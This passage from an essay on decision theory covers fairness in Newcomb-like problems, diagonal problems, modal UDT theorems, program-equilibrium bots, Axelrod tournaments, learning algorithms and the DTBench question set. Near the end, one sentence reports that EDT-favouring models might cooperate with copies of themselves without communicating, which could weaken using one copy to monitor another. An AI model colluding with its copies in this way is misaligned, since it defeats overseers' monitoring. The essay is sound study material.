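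Schwarz replies that the predictor has treated the two players differently, because the CDT agent's first box contains a debt and the EDT agent's doesn't. That is true, and the CDT agent would lose $100 by keeping her box. The Adversarial Offer is a better example of a voluntary loss, because the buyer can always decline and lose nothing.

### Extracting money from EDT and FDT agents

Yudkowsky and Soares use XOR blackmail to make a similar charge against EDT. They call EDT agents "systematically exploitable" because anyone who can predict them well can collect $1,000 from them by sending the right letter, while CDT and FDT agents would pay nothing.

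The two charges aren't exactly alike. Everyone agrees that a buyer who declines the Adversarial Offer loses nothing, but an evidentialist who has received the letter can say that refusing to pay has a downside, because everyone who receives it and refuses has termites. To show that paying is a waste, a critic has to argue that people who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse. An evidentialist may object that this comparison includes people who never received a letter.

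Wells's coin-toss problem is a closer match for the offer to cancel the sale. In that problem, an EDT agent pays $2,000 not to see a light that would lead it to overpay for a box. The EDT agent, like the CDT agent on Monday, is paying to prevent its own later choice.

An FDT agent pays nothing in the Adversarial Offer or XOR blackmail. But whether FDT agents ever lose money voluntarily depends on when we start counting gains and losses. An FDT hitchhiker who has reached the city gives the driver $1,000 although she could refuse at no cost, which is a voluntary loss if we start counting in the city. If we start in the desert, the $1,000 paid for her rescue.

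## Ruling out rigged problems

Winnings, adoption scores and tests of exploitability are no use for comparing theories if a problem pays people simply for following a particular one. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q. At 7 a.m. the predictor inspects each player, leaves box B empty for followers of Q, and puts $1,000,000 in it for everyone else. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. Nobody's choice affects what is in box B, so everyone takes both boxes. Followers of Q leave with $1,000 and everyone else leaves with $1,001,000, although they all made the same choice.

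Q could be any theory, so no theory is safe from this predictor. A comparison needs a definition of fairness that excludes this problem, and it matters a great deal whether that definition also excludes Newcomb's problem.

### Definitions of fairness

Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if the outcome depends on the agent only through the decisions they make in that problem, including future ones. In such a problem, an agent who one-boxes after calculating expected utilities must have the same prospects as an agent who one-boxes because "one" comes early in the alphabet. The problem with the predictor who hates Q is not decision-determined, because the predictor looks at the player's theory.

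The rule applies to how a problem works, and past results can be misleading about that. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone sick for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one gene sick for a month and those with another gene sick for a day. By coincidence, only people with the first gene have ever taken B. The records then show a week of sickness for A and a month for B, as if only the choice mattered, but someone who knows she has the second gene should take B. To apply Yudkowsky's definition, one has to check that each step producing the outcome uses nothing about the agent except her decisions. Chance is allowed, so a problem in which the predictor fills the box for 90% of one-boxers still qualifies.

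Newcomb's problem passes this test in its usual form. The payoff depends on the agent's decision twice, once when the predictor decides whether to fill box B and once when the agent takes the boxes. Nozick's original version fails because he adds, in a footnote to the 1969 essay, that the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who one-boxes because of a coin toss therefore does worse than someone who one-boxes after reflection.

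Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed a similar definition. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. The words "at hand" exclude a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, because the payment depends on a decision in a different problem. The wiki entry *Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky, 2017) lets payoffs depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. The transparent-box problem is fair only if policies count, because its prediction is about a choice that the agent may never face.

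With this definition, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems, not just a list of famous ones. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT loses to a rival. Because the claim also covers problems that nobody has invented yet, it depends heavily on what counts as fair.

### Whether Newcomb's problem is fair

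Causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's problem is rigged because it rewards irrationality. They think a predictor who pays one-boxers is not much fairer than one who pays people for following EDT, and that one-boxers and two-boxers never had the same opportunities.

Yudkowsky works out that the definition of fairness that would suit this complaint is that a problem is action-determined, meaning that the only fact about an agent that affects the outcome is what the agent has already done. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined because the predictor decides whether to fill the box before the agent acts. In action-determined problems, no agent can do better than a well-informed CDT agent, which also never has a reason to pay to bind itself in advance.

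For the wider class of decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria. She lists every decision she could make, notes what agents who make each decision get on average, and makes the one with the best result. If the list is accurate and the same for everyone, no agent can do better on these problems. So each definition of a fair problem has a theory that wins by it, and choosing the definition largely determines the winner.

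A causalist can defend the narrower definition by arguing that people make decisions in order to bring about good effects through their acts. On this view, a predictor who responds to the decision itself is using it for something else, like a predictor who pays people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which a selfish driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue someone and wants $100 in return. The driver has no interest in how the hitchhiker reasons, and would want the same information about a sealed crate that either does or doesn't produce $100 on arrival. Such problems come up in ordinary life because people can guess one another's intentions to some extent, and even a very slight influence on those guesses changes the expected values.

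This is a good reason to care how theories perform outside the narrower class, though a causalist can still deny that performance there measures rationality. The example also doesn't meet Yudkowsky's own definition. Some people blush more easily than others, and some wrongly believe they will pay, so a real driver's judgement depends on more than the hitchhiker's decision. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and calls such problems "decision-contaminated".

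### Fair by definition, but built against one theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* (drnickbone, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, soon showed that a problem can satisfy the definition and still single out a theory. Its examples target timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In one, a truthful predictor offers the usual two boxes and explains how it filled them. Before the player came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if the agent took both.

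A TDT player reasons that the simulated agent must decide as she does. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so she one-boxes. Players with other theories can follow her reasoning and conclude that the simulated agent one-boxed and box B is full, so they take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. If box A held nearly $1,000,000, they would win almost twice as much as she does.

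The predictor never examines the player. Anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. The problem is therefore fair by Yudkowsky's definition and by the causalist's narrower one. Replacing TDT with FDT produces a fair problem where FDT loses to CDT.

Several replies to the post say that TDT players don't face the same problem as everyone else. A CDT player knows that she is not the simulated agent, but a TDT player can't be sure of this. She lacks this information because she follows TDT, regardless of what she decides. That seems unfair, but none of the definitions rules out a problem for this reason.

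Another suggestion is to let agents distinguish themselves from the simulation. Suppose two TDT programs are identical except that a comment in one reads "Alice" and a comment in the other reads "Bob". If the predictor simulated Alice, then Alice has to one-box, but Bob can see that the simulated program is not his own and take both boxes. drnickbone points out that programs that treat such small differences as important may refuse to cooperate with each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that Bob will still lose in the version where the predictor simulates Bob. The trick also fails if the predictor reveals only that the simulated agent follows TDT.

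Yudkowsky and Soares admit the gap in a footnote to the FDT paper. They imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a fair comparison would compare the FDT agent's result in "act differently from the FDT agent" with the CDT agent's result in "act differently from the CDT agent". For drnickbone's problem, this means comparing how each theory's agents do when the predictor simulates an agent that follows the same theory. In the table, CDT agents are assumed to be sure they are not in a simulation.

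| Theory that the predictor simulates | Box B | A TDT player gets | A CDT player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | Empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If each theory faces its own version, TDT wins by $999,000, as it would in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. If both theories face both versions, CDT wins by $1,000 in total. The footnote's proposal gives the more sensible answer here, but the two theories then no longer face the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also say it is unclear how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another "in a reasonably principled and general way", or whether a match always exists. Their claim to have found no intuitively fair problem where FDT loses therefore depends heavily on intuitions about which problems are fair.

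One commenter tried to remove the unfairness by treating the two theories alike within a single problem. The predictor tosses a fair coin, simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. Only the simulated TDT agent does, so box B is full half the time. TDT players average $500,000 and CDT players $501,000.

Another commenter replied that the CDT players are still making a mistake and are lucky that it costs them so little. If CDT recommended one-boxing, both simulated agents would one-box, and CDT players would get $1,000,000. If TDT recommended two-boxing, TDT players would get $1,000. So TDT players do as well as they can, given how others choose, and CDT players do not, but they still end up $1,000 ahead of TDT players. A causalist would reject this description, since the box is already full or empty.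 But even someone who accepts it has to give up the idea that the best theory always earns the most money, because an agent in this problem can win as much as possible for itself and still win less than another agent.

### A theory that nobody beats

A theory can avoid being beaten in drnickbone's problem, but its followers then win much less money. *Identity and quining in UDT* discusses the same problem with UDT as the simulated theory. UDT agents one-box for $1,000,000, CDT agents take $1,001,000, and a UDT agent who had the chance would change its own theory before playing. If a new theory recommends two-boxing when the predictor simulates that theory, Box B is empty for everyone. Followers of the new theory then do as well as anyone, but nobody can get more than $1,000.

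The post defends this result from the standpoint of someone building an agent. The builder can't change what the new theory recommends, or therefore what is in box B, so building a different agent wouldn't earn more. One commenter objects that the theory's followers get $1,000 when they could have had $1,000,000. On this view, the new theory never does worse than its rivals, but only because it makes everyone poorer. The objection seems right if the aim is to get rich, but it is weaker if the aim is a theory that nobody would want to replace, which is closer to what defenders of UDT had hoped for.

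Randomising can also help, depending on what the predictor looks at. Suppose a predictor runs one simulation of a theory and penalises any player who makes the same choice. If the theory chooses at random with equal odds, every choice is equally likely to bring the penalty, so no rival can do better. This strategy fails in drnickbone's other problem, where the player must take exactly one of ten boxes, only one of which holds $1,000,000. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box the agent is least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if several tie.

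A TDT player does best by taking each box with 10% probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1, and she finds it 10% of the time, for an average of $100,000. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1 for a certain $1,000,000. With a thousand boxes, her average falls to $1,000 and theirs stays the same. The problem works against players who randomise because the predictor responds to their probabilities rather than to one random choice.

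### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct a problem of this kind for any decision theory, called XDT, so that its followers can do worse than somebody else. The player must take either a transparent box, which holds $1,000, or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it. The player knows all this.

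| What XDT permits | Opaque box | XDT's followers get | Followers of a suitable rival get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits either box, a follower might still take the transparent one and do as well as the rival, but following XDT doesn't guarantee that. Adding an exception to XDT doesn't help either, because "obey XDT, except take the opaque box in this problem" is a new theory, and the recipe yields a problem for it too.

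In EDT's version, taking the opaque box would be conclusive evidence that EDT permits it, and so that the box is empty. An EDT agent therefore takes the transparent box for $1,000 and leaves $2,000 in the opaque one. An FDT agent facing FDT's version does the same. CDT gives no stable answer in its own version. If CDT forbids taking the opaque box, the box holds $2,000 and a CDT agent should prefer it, but if CDT permits taking it, the box is empty and the agent should prefer the transparent one. Joyce's solution to Death in Damascus, which permits either act, doesn't help here because the opaque box is empty whenever CDT permits taking it.

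Gloria faces the same difficulty. She is supposed to know what each decision earns and make the best one. But in the version of the problem built from her own choice, taking the transparent box makes the opaque one better, and taking the opaque box makes the transparent one better, so she can't do both. For some decision-determined problems, then, Yudkowsky's unbeatable agent doesn't exist.

This problem is harder to dismiss as unfair than Newcomb's problem. Its two boxes hold the same amounts for every player, so a causalist can't say that some players had better opportunities. It also doesn't require anyone to predict the player. Whoever sets up the boxes only has to work out what XDT recommends, which must be possible if people can follow XDT.

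Skalse distinguishes three standards for judging whether followers of different theories face the same problem here. Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states, acts, consequences and utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing. They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose. The table applies these standards to followers of different theories who know which theory they follow and can foresee what they will do.

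| Standard of sameness | Skalse's boxes | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Same | Same | Same |
| Experiential | Same | Same | Usually different |
| Epistemic | Different | Different | Usually different |

Only the epistemic standard excludes Skalse's problem. An XDT agent who considers taking the opaque box expects to find it empty, while a follower of a rival theory may expect $2,000. But the same standard excludes Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer who can foresee their choices have different beliefs about box B, as Weatherson pointed out in reply to Ahmed. Skalse notes that the two could still face the same problem if neither could predict her own choice, but much of the argument about Newcomb's problem assumes that agents can predict their choices.

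The experiential standard keeps Skalse's problem and the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. It excludes the transparent version, where one-boxers usually see $1,000,000 and two-boxers usually see an empty box. FDT's defenders would then lose one of the cases that separate it from EDT. None of the three standards excludes Skalse's problem while keeping all the problems that FDT's defenders rely on.

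Skalse also considers the reply that XDT makes the right decision even though others do better. XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box, and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. An FDT agent would reason this way. But someone who follows another theory, takes the opaque box and finds $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. The rational act would then depend on which theory a person already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two people face different problems after all.

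### What the theorems prove

drnickbone's argument was informal, and terms such as "decision theory" and "fair" could have hidden a loophole. Benja Fallenstein closed it by restating the argument in provability logic, a system for reasoning about what a set of axioms can prove. The axioms are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers. A modal decision theory, in this setting, is one that chooses an act on the basis of what it can prove about the problem. The problem itself may run the agent to find out what it does.

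Fallenstein's version of fairness is extensionality. Let a and b stand for the acts of two agents, and P(a) and P(b) for the outcomes that the agents get in problem P. The problem is extensional if PA's logic of provability can establish that

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In words, if two agents do the same thing, they get the same outcome.

Now take any modal decision theory T. Let b be the act that T chooses in the following problem:

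P(a) = the second-best outcome if a = b

P(a) = the best outcome if a ≠ b

This is a diagonal problem. A theorem about provability logic guarantees that it has exactly one solution, even though T's choice and the problem depend on each other. The problem is extensional because the only fact about the player that matters is whether her act matches b. T's followers always match b and get the second-best outcome, while an agent that always does something else gets the best. The construction works for every T, so no modal decision theory gets the best available outcome in every extensional problem.

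Fallenstein also proved a more encouraging result about a modal version of UDT, which the programmer Vladimir Slepnev devised. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that one of its acts would lead to it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome, and so on. It performs the first act for which it finds a proof. In its own diagonal problem, it can prove only that it will get the second-best outcome whatever it does, so it performs the first act on its list and does worse than any agent that performs the second.

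The theorem is that for every extensional problem there is some true axiom φ that fixes this. If modal UDT searches for proofs from PA and φ together, it gets the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem. The proof relies on the fact that each act in an extensional problem leads to one outcome, whoever performs it. Call the outcome of act 1 f(1), the outcome of act 2 f(2), and so on. For a problem with m acts, Fallenstein's axiom is

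φ = "act 1 leads to f(1), and act 2 leads to f(2), …, and act m leads to f(m)"

This is the complete table of acts and outcomes. An agent that starts with it only has to read off the best row.

The two results are compatible because each problem has some axiom φ that solves it, but no single φ solves every problem. In the diagonal problem built against plain modal UDT, the table lists the second-best outcome for act 1 and the best outcome for act 2. Modal UDT with that table as an axiom performs act 2 and wins. But adding the axiom makes it a different theory, with its own diagonal problem that the old table doesn't help it solve. Citing the theorem as proof that UDT is the best theory for fair problems would be misleading, because any agent that knew the table and wanted the best outcome would do just as well.

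*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem. In an extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal theory, as long as it can prove which act the other theory chooses and which outcome follows. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome downwards, so it either reaches that act and outcome or stops earlier at an outcome at least as good.

A comment on the post adds that nobody needs to write the table into the axioms. It is enough to assume that PA is consistent, in a strong enough sense. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction and □ for "PA proves that". Then □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and □□⊥ means that PA proves that PA proves one. The new axiom is

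¬□ⁿ⊥

which denies the statement with n boxes. When n is large enough, the axiom settles every question that modal UDT has to answer about the problem, including what each act leads to. An axiom like this contains no information about anyone's payoffs, so modal UDT now has to work out the table for itself. But the n that is large enough still depends on the problem, and for any fixed n there is a diagonal problem that requires a larger one.

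### Whether diagonal problems reward more than computation

The stronger result supports a reply to diagonal problems in general. To win by reasoning, a CDT agent has to work out what the UDT agent will do and then do something else, so it needs to compute for longer than the UDT agent does. Unsurprisingly, an agent with more time to think does better. The UDT agent could do equally well if someone told it what the CDT agent was going to do. On this view, the CDT agent wins because it has more information rather than better judgment, so the problem doesn't count against UDT.

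That explains how a reasoning agent beats UDT, but an agent can also win without reasoning. In the diagonal problem against plain modal UDT, a program that always performs the second act gets the best outcome. It wins by luck and will do badly elsewhere. So the reply defends UDT well as a way of reasoning, but it doesn't defend the claim that UDT's followers win at least as much as anyone else in every fair problem.

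A different limit appears when a predictor has to reason about the agent. Extensional problems can include a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor simply runs the agent to see what it does. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, found two very simple problems where the predictor looks for a proof instead. The agent can do *a* or not do *a*, and the outcomes are

Problem 1: good if and only if □(the agent does *a*)

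Problem 2: good if and only if □(the agent does not do *a*)

An agent that always does *a* gets the good outcome in Problem 1, and one that never does *a* gets it in Problem 2. But no modal decision theory can get the good outcome in both.

A modal theory chooses by what is provable. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so the same proofs would exist in both problems and a modal theory would do the same thing in both. PA can prove this. To win both times, the theory must do *a* in one problem and not in the other, and PA must be able to prove each of these facts. PA could then prove its own consistency. Since PA is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, so at least one of the required proofs doesn't exist.

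These problems are not extensional, because two agents can do the same thing and still get different outcomes if PA can prove it about only one of them. This doesn't look rigged, since the predictor is only trying to find out what the agent will do. A definition strict enough for Fallenstein's optimality theorem therefore excludes some of the simplest predictors.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, where the outcome depends on how hard the agent is to predict. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows UDT and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor in full.

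The agent can find out what the predictor did by running the simulation. The prediction then looks independent of the agent's choice, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and the agent two-boxes. The predictor can't follow the simulation, but it knows that a UDT agent with that much computing power will reason this way. It leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A crude program that always takes one box is easy to predict and gets $1,000,000.

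Extra computing power isn't always harmful. In a formal model by Slepnev, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs, one using PA and the other ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory). ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA's theorems are true.

| Predictor | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searches all proofs in PA | Searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
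| Searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit | Searches all proofs in PA | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent's axioms are strong enough to show that the predictor's conclusions are correct, so it can prove that box B will be full if it one-boxes. In the second row, the agent can search for longer but can't prove that the predictor's axioms are sound, so it never finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. Having computing power without grounds for trusting the predictor hurts the agent.

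Chris Leong's LessWrong post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* drew opposing answers. Leong argues that the problem is unfair by the standard of the FDT paper. Two agents may both be about to one-box, but the predictor may get one of them wrong because that agent is too complicated for it to follow. The payoff then depends on the agent's algorithm as well as its decision. Slepnev agrees that the problem doesn't seem fair "in spirit". He has defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, and this problem fits none of them. One class uses formulas of provability logic, and another uses programs that can consult an oracle about whether other programs ever halt. He hasn't found a satisfactory class that covers ordinary programs without an oracle.

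In an earlier discussion, one participant proposed ruling out rigged problems by letting a problem depend only on the agent's strategy, meaning a list of what the agent does in each situation, and not on the code that produced it. Agent Simulates Predictor can't be stated under this rule. Another participant replied that the rule doesn't hold in the real world. Someone could copy an agent's code, rename everything in it, and run the copy deep inside some other system. There may be no practical way to discover that what happens in that system depends on the agent's decision.

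Wei Dai objects to excluding the problem. Dai regards a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and thinks this one captures something about bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example from Soares and Fallenstein, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it predicts people very well, so she writes 9. The UDT agent simulates her, sees the 9, and writes 1. She gets $9 because only the agent can predict the other player.

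Dai also doubts that the problem is impossible to solve. If some theory can handle it without doing worse elsewhere, a definition of fairness that excludes the problem only helps theories that fail it, and Dai would rather judge theories on the problems agents will actually face. Leong suspects that any theory that does well here will do badly on other problems, and thinks that losing to a weaker player is sometimes just bad luck. Neither proves whether the trade-off can be avoided, which matters most because a loss in this problem is no evidence of a defect if it can't.

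Bargaining raises a further difficulty for defenders of FDT, because FDT-style agents pay attention to how other players reason. Suppose two players must divide $10, and one is a rock with "$9" painted on it. An FDT-style agent accepts the remaining $1 from a natural rock, since refusing wouldn't deter anything, but refuses the same demand from a player who hopes it will give in. The rock gets $9, while another FDT-style agent would probably get $5. Defenders call this comparison unfair because the payoff depends on why the player demands $9. Critics answer that a game against an FDT-style agent then can't be guaranteed to be fair, which is odd for a theory whose followers are supposed to deal well with one another. The defenders' best reply is that nobody can profit from the difference by building a rock. The agent would treat that rock as the builder's demand and accept it with a probability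 low enough that the builder averages slightly less than $5.

Another participant in the discussion of Leong's question makes Agent Simulates Predictor fair by repeating it. In each round, the predictor has enough computing power to know everything that happened in earlier rounds, and it learns from them to forecast the next choice. In the long run, only the agent's policy matters, because an agent that consistently one-boxes becomes predictable however complicated its code is. But repetition also gives a CDT agent a causal reason to one-box, because each choice affects later forecasts, as Yudkowsky pointed out about Newcomb's problem with a predictor who relies on reputation. The repeated version therefore no longer separates UDT from CDT for most of its rounds.

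## Tests on programs, learning algorithms and language models

The scores so far come from working out what each theory's followers would do in a stated problem. Researchers have also run agents and counted the results. Those scores depend on the problem, but they can also change with the opponents in a tournament, the training of a learning algorithm, or the wording of a question to a language model.

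### Programs that read each other's code

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between computer programs. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as PA proves only true statements.

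When FairBot plays itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA can prove S. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". A proof of S would make FairBot cooperate, which would make S true, and PA can verify this from FairBot's code. So PA proves S, and both copies cooperate. The same argument works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, whereas an older design, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of its own code.

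FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn more. PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For this second proof it uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with DefectBot.

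The table uses the smaller payoffs from the twin problem: each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The last column adds KindBot, an opponent invented for illustration that cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Average of these four | Against KindBot |
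|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other programs against each of the first four opponents, so no mix of those four can put another program ahead of it. DefectBot ties with it if every opponent is a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and FairBot ties with it if there are no CooperateBots. But if KindBots make up more than 20% of the field and the first four opponents are equally common, FairBot comes first.

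Even CooperateBot can win if TrollBots make up more than half of the field and the first four opponents are again equally common. TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot is the only one of the four that does, so it gets 2 against TrollBot and the others get 1.

Barasz and colleagues show that this problem is general. They consider modal agents, programs that choose by what they can prove about their opponents. If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third one cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Like the diagonal problems, this rules out a program that does best everywhere. Barasz and colleagues still think PrudentBot is good enough against the opponents one might expect to meet, since a TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally. That is plausible, but it is a judgement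 about how common each opponent is, which the tournament can't measure.

PrudentBot's success also depends partly on the game being the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents, another modal agent beats all of them, so neither player can settle on a best program. This happens because the programs are deterministic, and letting them randomise restores an equilibrium.

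These tests don't rank decision theories. Suppose a CDT agent has to submit a program to play against PrudentBot. Submitting DefectBot would earn 1 and submitting FairBot would earn 2, because PrudentBot reads the submitted code and responds to it. The agent's choice of program causes the cooperation. CDT therefore recommends FairBot, so a win for FairBot or PrudentBot doesn't show that FDT is better than CDT.

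### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known tournaments also compared strategies. In 1980, Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan invited people to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He received 14 entries, according to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021). Every program played every other for 200 rounds, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* adds that Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both this tournament and a second one. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

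Many people concluded that a good strategy should be nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear, but tit-for-tat also needs enough opponents who will cooperate. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does, so it wins tournaments by collecting high scores from matches in which both sides cooperate. The second tournament had enough such opponents, since entrants already knew how well tit-for-tat had done and the top strategies cooperated almost perfectly with one another.

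*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the second tournament with the same field of entrants, and tit-for-tat came first again. It also repeated Axelrod's statistical analysis, which predicts each program's overall score from its scores against five representative strategies. The prediction accounted for about 96% of the variation in overall scores, so a program's success depended largely on how it did against a few kinds of opponent.

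Changing a tournament's design can change which strategy wins. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies* (2011) found that the results depended strongly on the exact payoffs, even among games that all count as Prisoner's Dilemmas. With the payoffs fixed, whether cooperating was a good idea still depended on how the winner was decided. The strategy that led the first round, when every strategy was still playing, could differ from the overall winner.

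These tournaments are even less useful for comparing decision theories, because repetition gives a CDT agent a causal reason to cooperate, just as repeating Newcomb's problem gives it a causal reason to one-box.

### Learning algorithms in Newcomb-like problems

A learning algorithm's behaviour may come to resemble a decision theory even if its programmer never chose one. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which try actions repeatedly, estimate how much reward each one brings, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the problems it covers, the reward also depends on the learner's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action.

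In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds 5 and box B holds 10 or nothing. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills box B with probability p. The average rewards are

one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 5 + 10p

A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time finds that one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often. Both averages fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead. The learner ends up always two-boxing and earns 5 each time, although always one-boxing would have earned 10.

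Bell and colleagues prove that any such learner that keeps exploring, and whose estimates become accurate, can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose every action is the best available given that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable, but a learner that stops exploring too early can still settle on it, because it never learns how much more two-boxing would have earned.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts the man's probabilities but not his choice, and survival is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy. One common type of learner almost always takes the action with the highest current estimate and only occasionally tries the other. It can't choose each city half the time, so it never converges to any policy. Another type, which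 shifts its probabilities gradually as its estimates change, often converges in experiments if it moves slowly enough toward always taking the action with the highest estimate. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which that type can't converge either.

Whether the learner two-boxes like a CDT agent depends on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor forecasts each individual choice with 99% accuracy, one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and two-boxing 5.1, so the same algorithm learns to one-box. Other learning algorithms, which estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions, also favour one-boxing. An engineer can use these results to predict what a training method will produce, but they don't show which choice is rational.

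The difference can matter outside puzzles. Bell and colleagues imagine testing a self-driving car by randomly making it careful on some days and aggressive on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so careful driving may look best. Once people learn that the car is always careful, they may cut it off more often, making the benefits smaller than those measured in the test.

### Questions for language models

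Language models can answer questions about decision theory directly. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench. Epoch AI lists it as having 537 multiple-choice questions, nearly all of them original. Of these, 407 have right answers, such as questions about what CDT recommends in a particular case. Random guessing gets 40% of those 407 right. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

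The 2024 study found that models that answered more questions correctly also agreed with EDT more often on the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among its recent models. Agreement with EDT also rose when the models used more computation for reasoning. Anthropic measures this because models that favour EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

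The questions with right answers are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. Their index excludes the attitude questions. Epoch AI also excludes the attitude questions from its scores, because they have no objectively correct answers.

Even as a measure of attitudes, the score doesn't show that models prefer EDT to FDT. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the team behind the questions explain that the two theories almost always agree on this set. It contains a few problems that separate them, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail, but very few like the smoking lesion, because of the tickle defence. With this selection of problems, a model would get nearly the same score for agreeing with EDT as for agreeing with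 FDT.

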